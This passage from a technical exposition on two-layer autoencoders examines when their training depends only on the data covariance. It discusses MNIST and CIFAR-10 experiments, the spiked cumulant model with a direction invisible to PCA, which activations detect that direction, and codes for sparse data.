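Without a penalty, the network also reproduces the non-digit images well. This is stronger evidence than the error curve, because the theory predicts a linear map close to the identity, which has to work on inputs unlike the training data. Training stopped after a million steps of size 0.02, at $t=20{,}000$. The initial gain is 3.1. By the end of training, the formula gives a gain within 10% of 1 for every direction with $\Sigma_i^2$ above about $5\times10^{-5}$. To compute the prediction, Nguyen replaces all eigenvalues below $10^{-5}$ with that value, for which the gain is still 1.8. Directions with no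 variance keep their initial gain, so the network approaches the identity only in directions in which the digits vary.

### Photographs and a few neurons

Refinetti and Goldt similarly tested their order-parameter equations for networks with few neurons. They trained sigmoidal autoencoders with $K=2$, 4 and 6 neurons on 10,000 grey CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels each. The equations, solved with the covariance of these images, match the measured error throughout training. Refinetti and Goldt report the same for ReLU networks, and for networks with half as many neurons as pixels.

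They conclude that the projections of the images onto the weight vectors must be close to Gaussian. They note that this isn't obvious, since training makes the weights depend on the images. The early part of the curves is the more informative test, because late in training the encoder weights shrink until the activation is nearly linear, and the error of a linear network depends only on the covariance of the data.

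The qualitative results hold without the scaling assumptions. In another run on CIFAR-10, Refinetti and Goldt left the eigenvalues, the inputs to the neurons and the learning rates unscaled. The untied network with $K=5$ still reached the PCA error for five components as its encoder weights shrank and its decoder weights grew, while the tied network did not reach the PCA error for one component.

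### Why the covariance can be enough

For the wide ReLU network, data that are symmetric about zero affect the equations only through their covariance. Image data are not symmetric, since the negative of a digit image is not a digit image, and subtracting the mean doesn't change that. If the neuron distribution is still symmetric, the potential has one more term:

$$V+W=-\tfrac12\theta^\top(I-A)S\theta+\lambda\|\theta\|^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\langle\kappa\theta,(I-A)x\rangle\,|\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle|\big].$$

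The last term is zero when the two projections of $x$ in it are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. This can hold approximately even if the data are not Gaussian, because a projection onto a random weight vector is a weighted sum of many coordinates. By the central limit theorem, such sums tend to look Gaussian if the coordinates are not too strongly dependent.

The new term can be very small compared with the quadratic one. If all directions have the same variance and $s=\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle$, the ratio of the two terms is $\mathbb E[s|s|]/\mathbb E[s^2]$. In the earlier one-dimensional example with inputs 2 and $-1$, this ratio is $1/3$, and the network learns a clearly nonlinear function. For 784 independent coordinates, each as skewed as an exponential distribution, the ratio is typically about 0.003 for a random weight vector. The corresponding force, which is the derivative of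 the potential, is relatively larger, at about 5% of the quadratic force, but this fraction shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

Pixels are far from independent, so this doesn't prove anything about MNIST, but it does suggest why the wide network is a favourable case. Its neurons remain random mixtures of all the surviving directions, so the data's projections onto them stay nearly Gaussian. If a neuron turned toward one particular direction, its projection would instead follow the data's actual distribution along that direction.

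For bounded activations, the conjecture can't hold for every symmetric distribution. A tanh or erf network copies inputs at only one norm, so data with varying norms cause errors that Gaussian data with the same covariance don't. If half of the inputs have squared norm 0.5 and half 1.5, with uniformly random directions, their covariance is the same as that of high-dimensional Gaussian inputs of norm 1. In the single-radius approximation, an unpenalised erf network ends training with an error of about 0.014 on these data and zero on the Gaussian data. Always outputting zero would give an error of 0.5. Real data can deviate from Gaussian data in this way, since contrast varies between photographs. The MNIST experiments don't test this because they use the ReLU.

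### A direction that PCA cannot see

Matching error curves don't show that the covariance contains everything worth learning. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, by Vicente Conde Mendes and colleagues, studies data with a hidden direction that leaves no trace in the covariance. In this "spiked cumulant model", an input is

$$x=a\,u+S_v(b\,v+z),$$

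where $u$ and $v$ are nearly orthogonal random directions of length one, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the matrix $S_v$ shrinks the component along $v$ to variance 1. The latent variables $a$ and $b$ have mean zero and are dependent but uncorrelated. The covariance is then $I+\mathbb E[a^2]\,uu^\top$, so PCA finds $u$, while $v$ looks like any other noise direction.

The correlation exponent $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\mathbb E[a^kb]\neq0$. A value of 1 means ordinary correlation, which PCA can detect. For an example with $k^*=2$, Conde Mendes and colleagues take a standard Gaussian $a$ and set $b=-\sqrt2$ when $|a|<0.67$ and $b=\sqrt2$ otherwise, so $b$ depends on the size of $a$ but not on its sign.

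Their autoencoder is a single tied neuron, $\hat x=w\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$, with $\|w\|=1$ in the main theorem. Writing $s=\langle w,x\rangle$ and expanding the square gives the loss

$$\mathbb E\|x-w\,\sigma(s)\|^2=\mathbb E\|x\|^2+\mathbb E[\psi(s)],\qquad \psi(s)=\sigma(s)^2-2s\,\sigma(s).$$

Training therefore moves toward a direction in which the projection $s$ has a low average $\psi(s)$. For a linear neuron, $\psi(s)=-s^2$, so training finds the direction of largest variance, $u$. With any other shape of $\psi$, the loss depends on more than the variance.

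The weight vector starts with overlaps $m_u=\langle w,u\rangle$ and $m_v=\langle w,v\rangle$ of about $1/\sqrt d$. For a ReLU neuron and the example above, the leading terms of the gradient flow are

$$\frac{dm_u}{dt}\approx m_u,\qquad \frac{dm_v}{dt}\approx0.28\,m_u^2 .$$

At first there is almost no force toward $v$. The extra variance makes the overlap with $u$ grow exponentially, and it reaches order one after a time of order $\log d$. Once the neuron points partly along $u$, the dependence between $a$ and $b$ pulls it toward $v$ as well. Conde Mendes and colleagues proved that both overlaps reach a size independent of $d$ on this timescale. Their theorem assumes a smooth loss, so for the ReLU it applies to smooth approximations with the same relevant low-order coefficients.

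### Which activations find it

The shape of $\psi$ explains which activations succeed. For the ReLU,

$$\psi(s)=-\max(0,s)^2=-\tfrac12s^2-\tfrac12s|s| .$$

The even part is purely quadratic, so the variance is the only even statistic of $s$ that affects the neuron. The odd part responds to asymmetry. A correlation exponent of 2 creates a third-order moment, $\mathbb E[a^2b]$, which is odd and so affects the ReLU neuron, while an exponent of 3 creates the fourth-order moment $\mathbb E[a^3b]$, which is even and does not. For tanh, $\psi$ is even but not quadratic, so the fourth-order moment affects the neuron and the third-order moment does not.

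| Activation | Finds $v$ if $k^*=2$ | Finds $v$ if $k^*=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Not in general |
| tanh | Not in general | Yes |
| Sigmoid, ELU, Swish, GELU | Yes | Yes |
| $s^2$ | No | No |

ELU, Swish and GELU are smoother variants of the ReLU. Their $\psi$, like that of the sigmoid, has both an odd part and a non-quadratic even part. "Not in general" means that the activation fails for some latent distributions with this exponent. The ReLU fails, for example, when $a$ is Gaussian and $b=a^3-3a$. Other distributions with $k^*=3$ may also have higher-order odd moments, which the ReLU could detect. The quadratic activation does not even find $u$ quickly, because at length one, extra variance raises its loss.

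The positive entries in the table depend on the length of $w$. If a ReLU neuron has length $r$, $\psi$ is multiplied by $r^2(2-r^2)$, which is negative when $r^2>2$. Training then turns the neuron away from directions of high variance, as it does with overlong tied linear neurons.

The theorem uses exact averages over the data distribution. For $n$ training examples with $n/d$ fixed, Conde Mendes and colleagues computed the global minimum of the training loss with the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics. Simulations with $d=2000$ agree well with the result, and ReLU and ELU neurons find $v$ in the example with $k^*=2$. A plain tanh neuron deviates from the theory when data are scarce, but agrees with it if its input is divided by 4. The nonlinear neurons also need more examples than PCA to find $u$, whereas a specialised message-passing algorithm finds both $u$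 and $v$ as soon as there are enough examples for PCA to find $u$.

### Lower test loss and a worse representation

The nonlinear neuron has a higher reconstruction error than PCA even when it finds both directions, since no network with one hidden layer and a linear output can achieve a lower error than PCA. In the example, the linear neuron lowers the squared error by 2, whereas a ReLU neuron pointing along $u$ lowers it by 1 because it is active on only half of the inputs, and this difference is unrelated to $v$.

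Conde Mendes and colleagues measured the quality of the representation separately, by using the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$ to predict the sign of $\langle v,x\rangle$. They averaged inputs with the same label before classifying them, to make small differences visible. The linear network performed at chance level, while the nonlinear networks that had found $v$ did much better. Test loss was also a misleading way to compare the nonlinear networks. The ReLU network had a higher test loss than the ELU network but, given enough training data, predicted the labels better. Adding a second neuron lowered the loss for every activation they tried but slightly reduced the overlap with the hidden directions.

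However, the ranking depends on the task. Defining the labels by $v$ favours networks that find $v$. If $u$ defined the labels, PCA would have the advantage when data are scarce. The example therefore shows that a lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better representation, but it doesn't show that nonlinear features are always preferable.

### Whether this refutes the conjecture

The term $-\frac12s|s|$ makes what the single ReLU neuron learns depend on more than the covariance. It also produces the additional force in the wide network. The term has no effect on symmetric data in either case. The question for the wide network is whether its neurons ever reach a position where the term matters.

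Without a penalty, the autoencoder's neurons don't turn far toward $u$. Rescaled to Nguyen's normalisation, the example has $\Sigma_i^2=2$ along $u$ and 1 in all other directions. The component along $u$ grows faster for a while, but the other components catch up because every gain ends at 1. From $r_0=0.2$, the overlap of a typical neuron's direction with $u$ never exceeds about twice its initial value. For $d=2000$ this limit is roughly 0.04, so the force toward $v$, which depends on the square of the overlap, stays weak. The single neuron, by contrast, has a fixed length, so its other components shrink as the one along $u$ grows, until its overlap with $u$ is large.

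A strong penalty can change this. With $\lambda=0.6$, only the variance along $u$ exceeds the threshold $2\lambda=1.2$, so all the other components decay. From the same start with $d=2000$, the neurons' component along $u$ is as long as all the others combined at $t\approx11$, and afterwards the neurons point mostly along $\pm u$. The force toward $v$ is then no longer negligible. Since $x$ tends to have a positive component along $v$ when its component along $u$ is large in either direction, neurons of both signs tilt toward $+v$, and the network begins to predict the component along $v$ from the size of the component along $u$. The wide network can therefore learn structure beyond the covariance too, once few directions survive. The time this takes grows like $\log d$, so in the limit of large $d$ it doesn't happen within any fixed training time.

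Even then the reconstruction error would hardly change, because $v$ is one of $d$ directions and contributes only about $1/d$ of the total variance. Nguyen's conjecture concerns this error and averages taken over the weights, which can follow the covariance-only prediction whether or not the network learns $v$. The spiked cumulant model therefore limits the conjecture's scope without refuting it. The prediction is plausible while neurons mix many directions, but it provides little information about features that occupy only a few. For the same reason, the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 could have learned or missed such features and still fit the prediction well.

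### Sparse data

Sparse data have structure in every coordinate that the covariance can miss. Suppose the coordinates are independent and symmetrically distributed with variance 1, and each is nonzero with probability $p$. The covariance is then the identity matrix for every $p$. The equations of the wide tied ReLU network are the same as for Gaussian data with the same covariance, so its limiting solution does not depend on $p$.

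With a limited code, as in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders*, it can matter how the data are sparse. A simple example has $d$ neurons that each output only $+1$ or $-1$, according to the sign of $\langle w_k,x\rangle$, where the $w_k$ are orthonormal. If the decoder multiplies these signs by $cw_k$ and adds them up, the best $c$ gives a squared error per coordinate of

$$1-\big(\mathbb E|\langle w_k,x\rangle|\big)^2,$$

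provided that this average is the same for all neurons. For randomly oriented $w_k$ in high dimension the projections are nearly Gaussian, and the error is $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$ for any fixed $p$. For $w_k$ along the coordinate axes, it depends on the distribution of the nonzero values:

| Nonzero values | Error, random directions | Error, coordinate axes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.36 | $1-2p/\pi$ |
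| $\pm1/\sqrt p$ | 0.36 | $1-p$ |

When the nonzero values are Gaussian, random directions are better than the coordinate axes for every $p<1$, so the better of these two codes makes no use of the sparsity. When the nonzero values are $\pm1/\sqrt p$, the coordinate axes are better for $p>2/\pi\approx0.64$. The better code can therefore differ between two data sets with the same covariance.

Part of the loss comes from the linear decoder. With random directions, its output is approximately a shrunken copy of $x$ plus noise. If $p=0.1$ and the nonzero values are Gaussian, we can undo the shrinkage and then set every coordinate smaller than 2 in absolute value to zero. If we treat the noise as Gaussian, this reduces the error from 0.36 to about 0.15. The code therefore carries information about the sparse input that the linear decoder does not use.
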